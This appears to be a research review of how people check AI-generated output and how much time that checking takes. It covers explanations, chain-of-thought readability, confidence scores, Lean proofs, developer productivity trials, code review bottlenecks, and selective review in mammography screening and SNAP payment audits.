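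Two of their examples use highlighted text as the explanation, but the highlight is enough to check the AI's answer in only one of them. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough. If the question is whether a film review is positive, the AI might highlight a sentence praising the special effects. That sentence shows what influenced the AI, but the reader has to read the rest of the review to find out that it calls the film terrible.

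On this view, an explanation hardly needs to be *faithful*, meaning that it describes how the system reached its answer, to be useful for a single decision. A complete list of a model's numerical weights is faithful but useless to a reviewer. A link may be an excellent way to check a sentence even if the tool found it only after writing that sentence.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 earlier comparisons. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. They judged that the explanation did not allow verification in the other 24. None of those gave clear evidence of the same benefit, though three were ambiguous. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves when the results were already public, and some of their judgments look close. For example, they classified two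 studies that gave written rationales for multiple-choice questions on long material differently, apparently because the rationale was interactive in one of them.

Their argument also leads to a condition for saving time. Suppose a reviewer can tell for certain whether an answer is right and does the task by hand whenever it is wrong. If a check takes V minutes, the task takes T minutes by hand, and the tool is right a share *a* of the time, the average total is V + (1 − *a*)T minutes. This is less than T when the review ratio, V/T, is lower than the tool's accuracy, *a*. Even a tool that is right only 10% of the time saves time if a check takes less than a tenth as long as doing the task by hand. In an example from Fok and Weld, a tool with this accuracy helps a person who is right 80% of the time alone reach 82%.

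Many certificates can prove one answer but not its opposite. A legal path proves that a maze has a way out, but an illegal path doesn't prove that there is none. Fok and Weld expect that people would need the shortest path to each of three exits to check which is nearest. The memo's "not disclosed" has no certificate either, but a list of the documents and terms the tool had searched would at least show the analyst what it had not searched.

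### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models can write out their reasoning step by step, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. But following that reasoning can be as hard as answering the question, and then it doesn't make the answer easier to check than to work out independently.

In the article that the Kansas Press Association carried, Feigh cites a study in which AI reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. This seems to contradict the maze experiments, where explanations helped only on the hardest task. The results probably differ because a highlighted path stays easy to follow as the maze grows, while the reasoning behind a hard question tends to be hard to check too. An explanation's value depends on how much easier it is to follow than the task is to do, and the task's difficulty alone is a poor guide to that.

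Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to evaluate reasoning about arithmetic, factual and logic questions. The reasoning came in six formats, including a bare answer, a plain chain of thought, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of subproblems. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning, and the researchers planted a single error in 42 of the texts. Participants had to say whether there was an error and in which step.

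They preferred the formats with plans and subproblems but were better at finding errors in the plain chain of thought. With the preferred formats, they also raised more false alarms on correct reasoning, and they showed high trust and little willingness to check. A firm that chooses a review tool by asking its staff which one they like could easily pick the wrong one.

That experiment used only questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats, and the reasoning averaged fewer than four steps. Reasoning in real use can be much longer. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), users described long chains as repetitive and badly organised, and they lost track when the model corrected itself or jumped between ideas. Some gave up on judging the reasoning by reading it and searched the web instead, so they had more to read and still had to check the answer themselves.

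People may also misunderstand how the steps fit together. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether 80 participants could identify which parts of a reasoning text depended on which others, using 50 multiple-choice questions about 30 texts. They did poorly, and none did much better than the rest. A scientific background, experience with AI and longer deliberation made no difference. This difficulty matters most to a reviewer who finds a faulty step and wants to know whether the conclusion depends on it, and less to one who only has to check whether a stated fact is true.

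In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants had the most trouble spotting omissions in a chain of reasoning, just as an analyst does with missing caveats. Participants who noticed a flaw trusted the answer much less, but those who missed it trusted the answer almost as much as they trusted answers with sound reasoning.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides the best evidence in favour of explanations. It used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the AI answered 60% of them correctly. Participants saw the AI's answer alone or with one of three kinds of support.

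| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the language model's explanations, people's rate of recovery from the AI's wrong answers rose by 20 percentage points. If the explanations had only built trust, people would have agreed with more of those wrong answers. This was also the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. The result counts against Fok and Weld's claim that rationales for logical reasoning don't allow verification. The explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step against the text. People still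 failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) showed people model-written arguments for each of two possible answers, an approach that might keep them from simply following the AI. It found no evidence that this made people more accurate, or that people who talked with the model were more accurate than the model alone. Adding a second persuasive argument does not make checking easier. Fok and Weld suggest a similar approach, in which the system presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the person.

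Overall accuracy alone can hide both the help and the harm from an AI assistant. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, describes a study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged AI answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. They were right 62.5% of the time on their own, and 61.7% or 64.5% with one of two AI assistants. But where the AI was wrong, people caught 36.7% of the errors alone and only 20.6% with assistance. About a quarter more errors got through with assistance, even though overall accuracy barely changed. Illingworth, who summarizes the study in a newsletter, doesn't say how much the assistants explained their verdicts.

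### Links to the source

A link saves the reviewer time finding the right passage. Suppose (with an invented number) that links cut each lookup in the Home Depot memo from three minutes to one. A full check of 36 claims would then take 36 minutes instead of 108. With a loss of 600 minutes per escaped error, the break-even error rate would fall from 18% to 6%. If 12% of memos contain an error that matters, a full check is worthwhile only with links.

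Sources also helped people reject wrong answers in a preregistered experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers prepared its responses in advance so they could vary whether an answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or sources. Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

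Explanations did have one advantage, which was that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. A contradiction is easy to check because both statements are on the page, like the memo's mismatched sales figures for building materials and the whole company. But a firm can't count on wrong answers to contradict themselves, and a model that writes better will probably contradict itself less often.

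Even an answer without a link can help a reader find the evidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* looked at individual questions to see where the model's two suggested answers had helped. Many were about long texts, where people had missed a detail on the first reading but could easily find it once they knew what to look for. The suggestions sometimes didn't help readers who had already formed a strong opinion. On tedious questions that a careful person could answer alone, people sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion instead of reading carefully. A suggestion can therefore make checking easier if the reader goes back to the text, but it can also lead the reader to skip the check.

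Even with a link, the reviewer has to read the linked passage, because it may not support the claim next to it. Links also don't help the reviewer find missing caveats.

### Confidence scores and "The Checking Problem"

A confidence score can save time if it shows reviewers which outputs to skip, but not if it only makes them more sceptical in general. The second is roughly what happened in the LSAT experiment. Participants who saw probabilities recovered from more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct answers, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower.

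Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, gives scores a larger role. He wanted to explain why AI projects in regulated financial firms often succeed as demonstrations but never go into use. He tested four language models on six document tasks, such as extracting fees from fund documents and reconciling account balances, in three setups. In the plain setup, the model only did the task. In the "governed" setup, it also had to cite a source passage and state its confidence for each element, and to decline when the document didn't support an answer. The "verified" setup added a second pass in which the model reread its output against the source. He ran each of the 72 combinations three times, which produced 5,093 scored pieces of output.

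A combination passed the demonstration test if it got everything right on one case in one run. To be ready for production, it needed four properties:

- **Accuracy:** at least 99% of elements are correct across all cases and repeats.
- **Reproducibility:** the same input gives the same output every time.
- **Groundedness:** at least 95% of cited passages really occur in the source.
- **Detectability:** the confidence scores separate correct from incorrect elements, with a score of at least 0.70 on a standard measure. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct element has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

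For four of the tasks, Ahuja used a script to generate artificial documents. The script set the figures first and built the text around them, which gave him an answer key. The other two tasks used real fund filings, and a program checked whether the cited passages or numbers appeared in them.

Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration test, but only 32 met the production standard. Of the 25 that passed only the first, 22 fell short on accuracy, 15 on detectability, 8 on reproducibility and 6 on groundedness, and many failed on more than one of these. Ahuja acknowledges that accuracy was the most common problem, but three combinations failed on reproducibility alone, which a single demonstration can't reveal.

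He then calculated the review burden, the share of elements a person would have to inspect to keep errors down to 1% of elements. He set a confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The plain setup needed 100% review, the governed setup 49% and the verified setup 44%. The errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 governed combinations and 16 of 20 verified ones. That difference of one combination is too small to support Ahuja's claim that only the verified setup breaks the limit. The extra pass took 2.3 times as long as the plain setup and brought no detectable gain in accuracy.

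Ahuja concludes that the amount of review depends on whether a tool's confidence tracks its errors and whether a person can trace its citations. His numbers only partly support the first claim, and they support the second even less. The 100% review rate for the plain setup follows from his assumption that a reviewer without confidence scores has to read everything. But every model scored 100% when extracting fixed fields, in every setup. If a random sample of about 300 of these fields contained no errors, a firm could leave the rest unread without using confidence scores.

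The scores were weak, with average detectability of 0.63 in the governed setup, below Ahuja's own standard. Some of the saving therefore probably comes from tasks that had few errors to find. For summaries of real filings, the task most like writing an investment memo, detectability was 0.52, so an analyst who used the scores to decide which claims to skip would do about as well choosing at random.

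The governed setup introduced citations and scores at the same time, and the calculation sorted elements only by score. No people took part, so nobody measured how much faster a citation makes a check. The experiment with Theta makes Ahuja's claim about citations plausible, but confirming it would require timing reviewers with and without links. His test for groundedness checks only whether a passage exists, so a person still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

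### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has the clearest example of results that a machine can verify. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 manuscripts of mathematical results produced by one of its models. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

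To write a proof in Lean, a person or a model states the theorem as code and then supplies a chain of steps. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof. This checking takes computer time instead of a mathematician's time. Unless the kernel has a bug, it finds every invalid step, however long the proof is and whether it came from a careful mathematician or a model that is usually wrong.

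A Lean proof gives a much stronger guarantee than a readable chain of thought. A reader of an ordinary manuscript has to decide whether each step follows, and can miss a gap if the writing is persuasive. Nobody needs to read the steps of a Lean proof to know that they are valid, although mathematicians may still want to read them to understand why the theorem is true.

A reviewer still has to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Lean proves only the statement in the code, which can differ from the claim in the manuscript in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, which most readers would take to be false. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. "Every even prime number greater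 than 2 is a perfect square" is provable because there are no such primes. When a theorem has a dozen technical conditions, it may take an expert to notice that no object satisfies all of them.

A reviewer also has to check the definitions that the statement uses and any assumptions that the proof adds. Lean can automatically list the unproved assumptions behind a theorem, including unfinished steps. Definitions need more care, especially new ones that the model wrote, because a mistake in one can change the meaning of the whole theorem. Other mathematicians have already used and examined the definitions in Lean's shared library.

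How much a person must read now depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not the length of the proof. For the 125-page argument against Erdős's conjecture, that could mean a page or two of code. For a theorem in a field that few people have formalised, the new definitions alone could be long. Mathematicians must also still judge whether a result is new or worth knowing, because a valid proof doesn't show either.

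Ahuja's study contains a small example of the same weakness outside mathematics. He had a script produce every figure in the paper, a second program recompute the statistics, and an audit match each number to a verified result. All the checks passed even though one of the answer keys was wrong. The key listed a client as meeting certain legal size thresholds when the client's figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake. Ahuja found the error only because a result seemed implausible.

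A program could also check parts of an investment memo. For example, it could apply the rule that no product line's sales can exceed the whole company's, which would have caught the building materials error immediately. The analyst would still need to check that both figures cover the same period. A program can't check the "constructive" verdict until someone specifies what would make it true.

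## How much time does checking take in real work?

Few workplaces record how long people spend checking AI output. The most direct measurement comes from a 2025 trial in which software developers spent about 9% of their working time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Other evidence comes from company records, which show when work moved from one stage to the next, and from surveys, where people estimate their own time. Most of this evidence concerns software, because developers work on platforms that log and date every change.

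### Slower with AI, but convinced of the opposite

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. Tasks took two hours on average.

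Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists predicted an average reduction of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, based on 44 tasks with usable recordings.

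The 9% of time labeled "reviewing" is too little to explain the whole slowdown. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Reviewing would take about 11 of those 119 minutes, so the task would still take 108 without it. But the label probably covers only part of the time spent checking. The recordings had separate labels for testing code and for writing prompts, and a developer who doubts an output may do both. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reverted all the changes and solved it by hand. Much of an hour like that could fall under other labels, even though all of it was lost because the output was unreliable.

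The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-generated code. All of them said they had to change something in it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

Another developer typically reviewed each finished change, but the trial recorded only the author's time, including the time spent making corrections the reviewer asked for. Authors spent about as long on these corrections with AI as without it, so there is no sign that they submitted worse code. Reviewers may still have had more to read, because developers wrote 47% more code relative to the task's expected length when they could use AI, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

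AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. It did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of at least a third. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on familiarity moderate, but if it holds more widely, it is a problem for review, because the people who know the work best are likely to be the best at spotting errors and also have the least to gain from the tool.

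### The attempt to repeat the trial

A result about early-2025 tools may no longer hold, so METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer ones. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no difference. The developers timed whole tasks, so these figures include the time they spent checking.

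METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because developers withheld the tasks on which AI helped them most. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided problems that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

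Timing tasks had also become harder, because some developers worked on an unrelated task while an AI agent was busy and then had trouble saying how long either had taken. Some also said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI. METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of any change since early 2025, but the data are still a good reason not to apply the 19% slowdown to current tools.

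Researchers have measured larger time savings on tasks that a program can check. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues in which AI made developers 56% faster at building a basic web server. The developers could see the automatic tests that the server had to pass, so they had little to check by eye. The task also probably resembled much of the code the AI had learned from. Neither advantage applies to an analyst who has to approve a memo.

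### What company records show about review

The record from the company that He and colleagues studied is longer but doesn't include reviewing time. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. He and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to AI. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI use at April 2026 levels multiplied pull requests per developer by 1.46, with most of the gain building gradually as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

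The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month as the volume grew. This suggests that people spend a fixed amount of time on careful review, however much work arrives.

He and colleagues compared pull requests labelled as AI-authored with others by the same author and found no additional rounds of review. After the chief technology officer announced the target, the labelled pull requests drew about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. This delay is the study's closest measure of the verification burden, but it includes time when nobody is reviewing. If a reviewer reads for 20 minutes, waits a day for the author's answer and then reads for another 10 minutes, half an hour of work is recorded as a day. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label, so the unlabelled ones used for comparison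 may also have been unusual.

Code quality did not visibly decline. In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request was complete, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider a slight decline. But the number of pull requests had roughly tripled, so about five times as many were left unmerged. Some of these may have been awaiting a decision when the study ended. A count of merged work omits any time reviewers spent on the rest, which was also part of the verification burden.

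AI-written code gets less human attention at other organizations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces.

That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for much of it. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", the paper's term for the group with the strongest signs of automation. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so some of the difference reflects who uses AI most rather than how AI affects review.

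The most direct evidence of a bottleneck comes from a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University, summarized in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The study covered more than 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. After companies introduced AI agents, pull requests rose by 23%, but the rate at which teams completed planned tasks and features did not change significantly. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%. The share of cases in which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35%.

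These figures allow a rough estimate of the additional reviewing. With 23% more pull requests and 35% more comments on each, the total number of comments would have risen by about 66%. AI agents wrote 23.3% of all comments, so if people had written nearly all of them before, the number of human comments rose by about 27%. The share of employees who took part in review rose by 14%, so each reviewer wrote about 12% more comments on average. The underlying figures may cover different periods, and a comment can take ten seconds or an hour, so the estimate is a better guide to the direction of the change in workload than to its size.

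The data came from Jellyfish, a company that tracks engineering work for its customers. In a post on a preliminary version of the study, covering 500 companies, Jellyfish reported that code quality did not seem to be suffering. This is consistent with the rise in requested changes if reviewers caught the additional problems before anyone used the code. In that case, the longer reviews served their purpose, and a firm that shortened them to recover the lost time could let more errors through.

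### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, until users could install it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. To estimate the effect of AI, they matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

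| What they counted | Level after adopting all three, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between these two inputs at 0.25, which is low enough that more of one mostly can't make up for a lack of the other.

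A simplified version of the model shows how strong that limit is. Let X be the amount of code that arrives at a stage and H the human effort there, both starting at 1. With equal weights (an invented assumption) and an elasticity of 0.25, the output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even if the amount of code grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. A firm in this position would gain little from a faster tool until the human part of the work got faster too.

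The model doesn't show that checking is the human work that makes the gains shrink. The largest drop in the table is between lines of code and files changed, before a colleague has seen the code, and may be partly because AI writes longer code for the same purpose. Between pull requests and releases, people review the code, but they also decide what to build and prepare new versions for users. A team that releases monthly will have 12 releases a year however much it puts into each. The elasticity doesn't isolate the effect of checking either, because Demirer and colleagues estimated it from the same shrinking gains.

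Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any. Slow review can't explain the lack of growth in use, because these apps were already on sale. They suggest that the additional apps may be poor, or that users need time to find them.

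### Hours that workers say they save

Surveys cover work outside software and include direct questions about checking, but they rely on people's estimates of their own time. Most of the sponsors also sell products related to the problem. Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, found that rework takes up nearly 40% of the time employees save with AI. Platformer, a technology newsletter, says that much of that rework time went to extended reviews of AI-generated content. Workday's finding still implies a net gain, since an employee who saves five hours and loses two of them to rework is three hours ahead.

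Foxit, a maker of document software, reported a much smaller net gain. Executives in its survey said AI saved them 4.6 hours a week but that they spent 4 hours and 20 minutes validating its output, which leaves 16 minutes. That gain is too small to trust, because if the executives overestimated their savings by 10%, or about 25 minutes, they would be losing time. The METR trial suggests that much bigger mistakes are possible, since its developers believed they had saved 20% of their time when they had lost 19%.

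The wording of such questions also matters. When asked how much time AI saves them, some people may already subtract the time they spend checking, so subtracting it again would count those hours twice. Others may consider only how quickly the draft appeared. Unless the question specifies which saving to report, the 16 minutes could be far too low or about right.

According to the automation company Zapier, workers spend 4.5 hours a week correcting AI output. That figure alone doesn't show whether AI saves time overall, because someone who spends 4.5 hours on corrections may have saved three hours or ten. A firm also can't tell from it whether the tool is poor or the staff use it a lot.

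IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports a survey by GitLab, which sells tools for software teams. In it, 85% of 1,528 professionals said that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to "reviewing and validating it". This is consistent with Chen and Stratton's finding that pull requests take longer to merge. But the survey measured opinions, not hours, and review could have become the bottleneck just because writing code got faster.

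When one person saves time by using AI, colleagues can also end up with extra work. BetterUp, a coaching company, and researchers at Stanford University studied what they call *workslop*, AI-generated work that looks finished but that a colleague has to interpret or correct. Suppose a manager saves 60 minutes by having AI write a report, then sends it to three colleagues who each spend 25 minutes finding and fixing its mistakes. The manager would truthfully report in a survey that AI saved an hour, but the firm would have lost 15 minutes overall.

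Platformer suggests that this often happens when executives hand AI-generated work to their subordinates, and offers it as one possible reason for the results of another survey. PricewaterhouseCoopers surveyed 4,454 chief executives, and 56% said their companies were getting nothing out of AI, while 12% said it had both raised revenue and cut costs. The explanation is plausible, but a company can also fail to profit from AI because its staff hardly use it, or because they save time on work that brings in no money.

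People who use AI heavily can give very high estimates of how much it speeds up their work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR report on Anthropic, whose employees estimated in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and one person's speedup does not carry over to the whole company. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

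Replacing people's estimates with automatic ones doesn't remove the problem. In a small exploratory study, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR considers them a soft upper bound and believes the true gain in productivity is substantially lower.

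People take on different work when AI makes it faster. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken 16 hours by hand. This appears to save 15 hours, but the researcher would never have built the chart without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, separately from how much faster they worked. Value is closer to what a firm cares about, but it is even harder to estimate than time.

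### Measuring the net saving

These figures should not be averaged because they measure different things. The METR trials give a percentage change in the author's working time, He and colleagues count pull requests and elapsed hours, and the surveys report hours that people remember or guess. The days a pull request spends in a review queue can't be converted into minutes of a reviewer's attention. The tools also differ, since the developers in the first METR trial used models from early 2025, while the records of He and colleagues run to April 2026, after three newer models had come out.

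Some of these time savings and losses should be added together rather than averaged. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI saves an author 30 minutes on a task but a colleague needs 20 more minutes to review the result. A trial that times authors would show a saving of 30 minutes, and a study of reviewers would show a loss of 20. The firm saves 10 minutes overall, whereas averaging the two results would give a saving of 5.

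A firm that wants to know its own net saving would need to record, for each task:

- the minutes that each person actively spends on it, including colleagues who review or repair the work
- the time it spends waiting, kept apart from the active minutes
- whether someone gave up on the tool's output and did the task by hand
- any errors that a second, independent check finds after approval

The second check can cover a random sample, but it has to include work that people did without AI, because people make errors too. Without a second check, a firm can't tell whether its staff spend less time checking because the tool needs less of it or because they have stopped doing it. Newman and colleagues mention a company, StrongDM, that instructs its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Its developers presumably spend no time on review, and a timesheet would show all of that time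 as saved.

The firm should also list the tasks first and then randomly assign which ones people do with AI. Otherwise, people will choose AI for the tasks that suit it. Developers in METR's second trial still skewed the selection by not listing tasks they did not want to do by hand. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that the developers don't choose themselves. The firm should count work that people would do only with AI separately, because there is no manual version to compare it with.

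Small time savings are hard to confirm, even in a well-designed trial. For the new recruits in METR's second trial, the result was uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that to 5 points would take nearly six times as many tasks, if the tasks varied as much as before. One team of analysts is unlikely to produce that many memos in a year, but it could still detect a large effect, such as memos taking half or twice as long.

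The number of errors may matter more than the time spent. Even a perfect time log would show a small time saving for the invented Tool B, although 15% of its results were still wrong after review, compared with 3% of the manual ones. A thorough second check of 100 random results from each would find about 15 errors in the tool's reviewed results and 3 in the manual ones, which is enough to show that using the tool does harm.

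## How can many outputs be checked without reading each one?

An analyst with thirty memos a quarter can read them all, but a firm with 10,000 outputs usually can't. The firm can find errors by sending only the doubtful outputs to people or by having software do the checking. It can also estimate how many errors there are by sampling the outputs that nobody read, or by using a small set of human labels to correct a machine's count, but these two methods fix hardly any of the errors.

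### Sending only the doubtful outputs to people

In *selective review*, a person sees only some outputs, chosen by risk or by the tool's confidence. To set the threshold, a firm first has people check a batch in full. It then sorts the batch by confidence score, works out the error rate in each band, and sends to review every band where that rate is above break-even. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 outputs look like this:

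| Confidence score | Outputs | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% or more | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| 90% to 98% | 250 | 15 | 6% |
| Below 90% | 150 | 45 | 30% |

The earlier 20-minute check, which finds 80% of errors, breaks even at an error rate of 4.5%, so the firm should review everything that scores below 98%. Checks, corrections and escaped errors then take 20,720 minutes in total, compared with 30,032 if the firm reviews everything and 39,600 if it reviews nothing. Reviewing only these outputs may also help reviewers stay alert, because 15% of the outputs they see are wrong, compared with 6.6% if they reviewed everything.

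The saving depends on the scores matching real error rates, a property called *calibration*. If outputs that score 98% or more are wrong 8% of the time, leaving them unread loses 28,800 minutes, while reviewing them would take 19,296. The firm would get no warning, because its reviewers see only the outputs that score below 98%, and that queue would look the same as before.

Poor calibration is fairly easy to fix if the scores rank the outputs correctly. The firm remeasures the error rate in each band and moves the threshold. If the ranking is also wrong, no threshold will help. This was nearly the case for the summaries of fund filings in Ahuja's experiment.

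### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence that selective review can work comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of breast screening in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 women with AI and 52,872 without.

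ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports early results of a 44% lower reading workload for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected. If the standard is two readings per examination, a 44% cut leaves about 1.1 readings each, so about one examination in eight would have had a second reader.

Screening with AI could find more cancers and still miss some that two readers would have caught. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers compared with 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from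 0.65 to 1.18. The trial just met its goal of showing that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it did not show that AI lowers the rate.

Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The AI greatly reduced the amount of reading, but it also helped detect cancers, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Its help with detection may have made up for cancers that a second reader would have found. A firm that uses scores only to skip reviews would not have that help.

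Every mammogram in MASAI also had at least one human reader, so the trial supports going from two readers to one but provides little evidence about going from one to none. The screening programme eventually learns of many cancers it missed because the women become ill, whereas readers of a wrong memo may never see any sign of the error.

### Errors in food-assistance payments

A reviewer can use a confidence score to choose which output to open, but then has to search it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated how much it would help to know where in the output to look. SNAP is the US programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states where payment errors amount to 6% or more of benefits must pay part of the benefits, so many are considering checking cases a second time before paying them.

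The simulation used federal audit records, which list the errors that auditors found in a sample of real cases. It compared three ways to spend reviewers' time:

- In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones, spending 10 minutes on each part of a case, such as earned income.
- In AI-based review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, and reviewers spend 5 minutes on each flag.
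- In combined review, reviewers check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases that have no flags.

Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above 6%. Combined review brought 26 of them below 6%, risk-based review 25, and AI-based review 19. In jurisdictions where both risk-based and combined review succeeded, risk-based review cost about seven times as much as combined review at the median.

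The gap comes from how long it takes to correct one error. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of flags are real and that reviewers correct 80% of the real ones, so at 5 minutes per flag, correcting one error takes about 8 minutes (5/0.64). Chohlas-Wood also assumed that a 10-minute search of a part containing an error succeeds half the time. If one search in five covers such a part (an invented share), correcting one error takes 100 minutes. Even when the simulated risk score identified exactly which cases contained an error, risk-based review still cost three times as much at the median, because reviewers had to find the error within the case.

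AI-based review fell short in many places because some errors leave no trace in the file. A language model can compare a payslip with the figure a caseworker typed, but it can't detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In the simulation, reviewing the cases flagged by AI quickly brought California's error rate below 6%, but in Massachusetts the flagged cases ran out while the rate was still above 6%.

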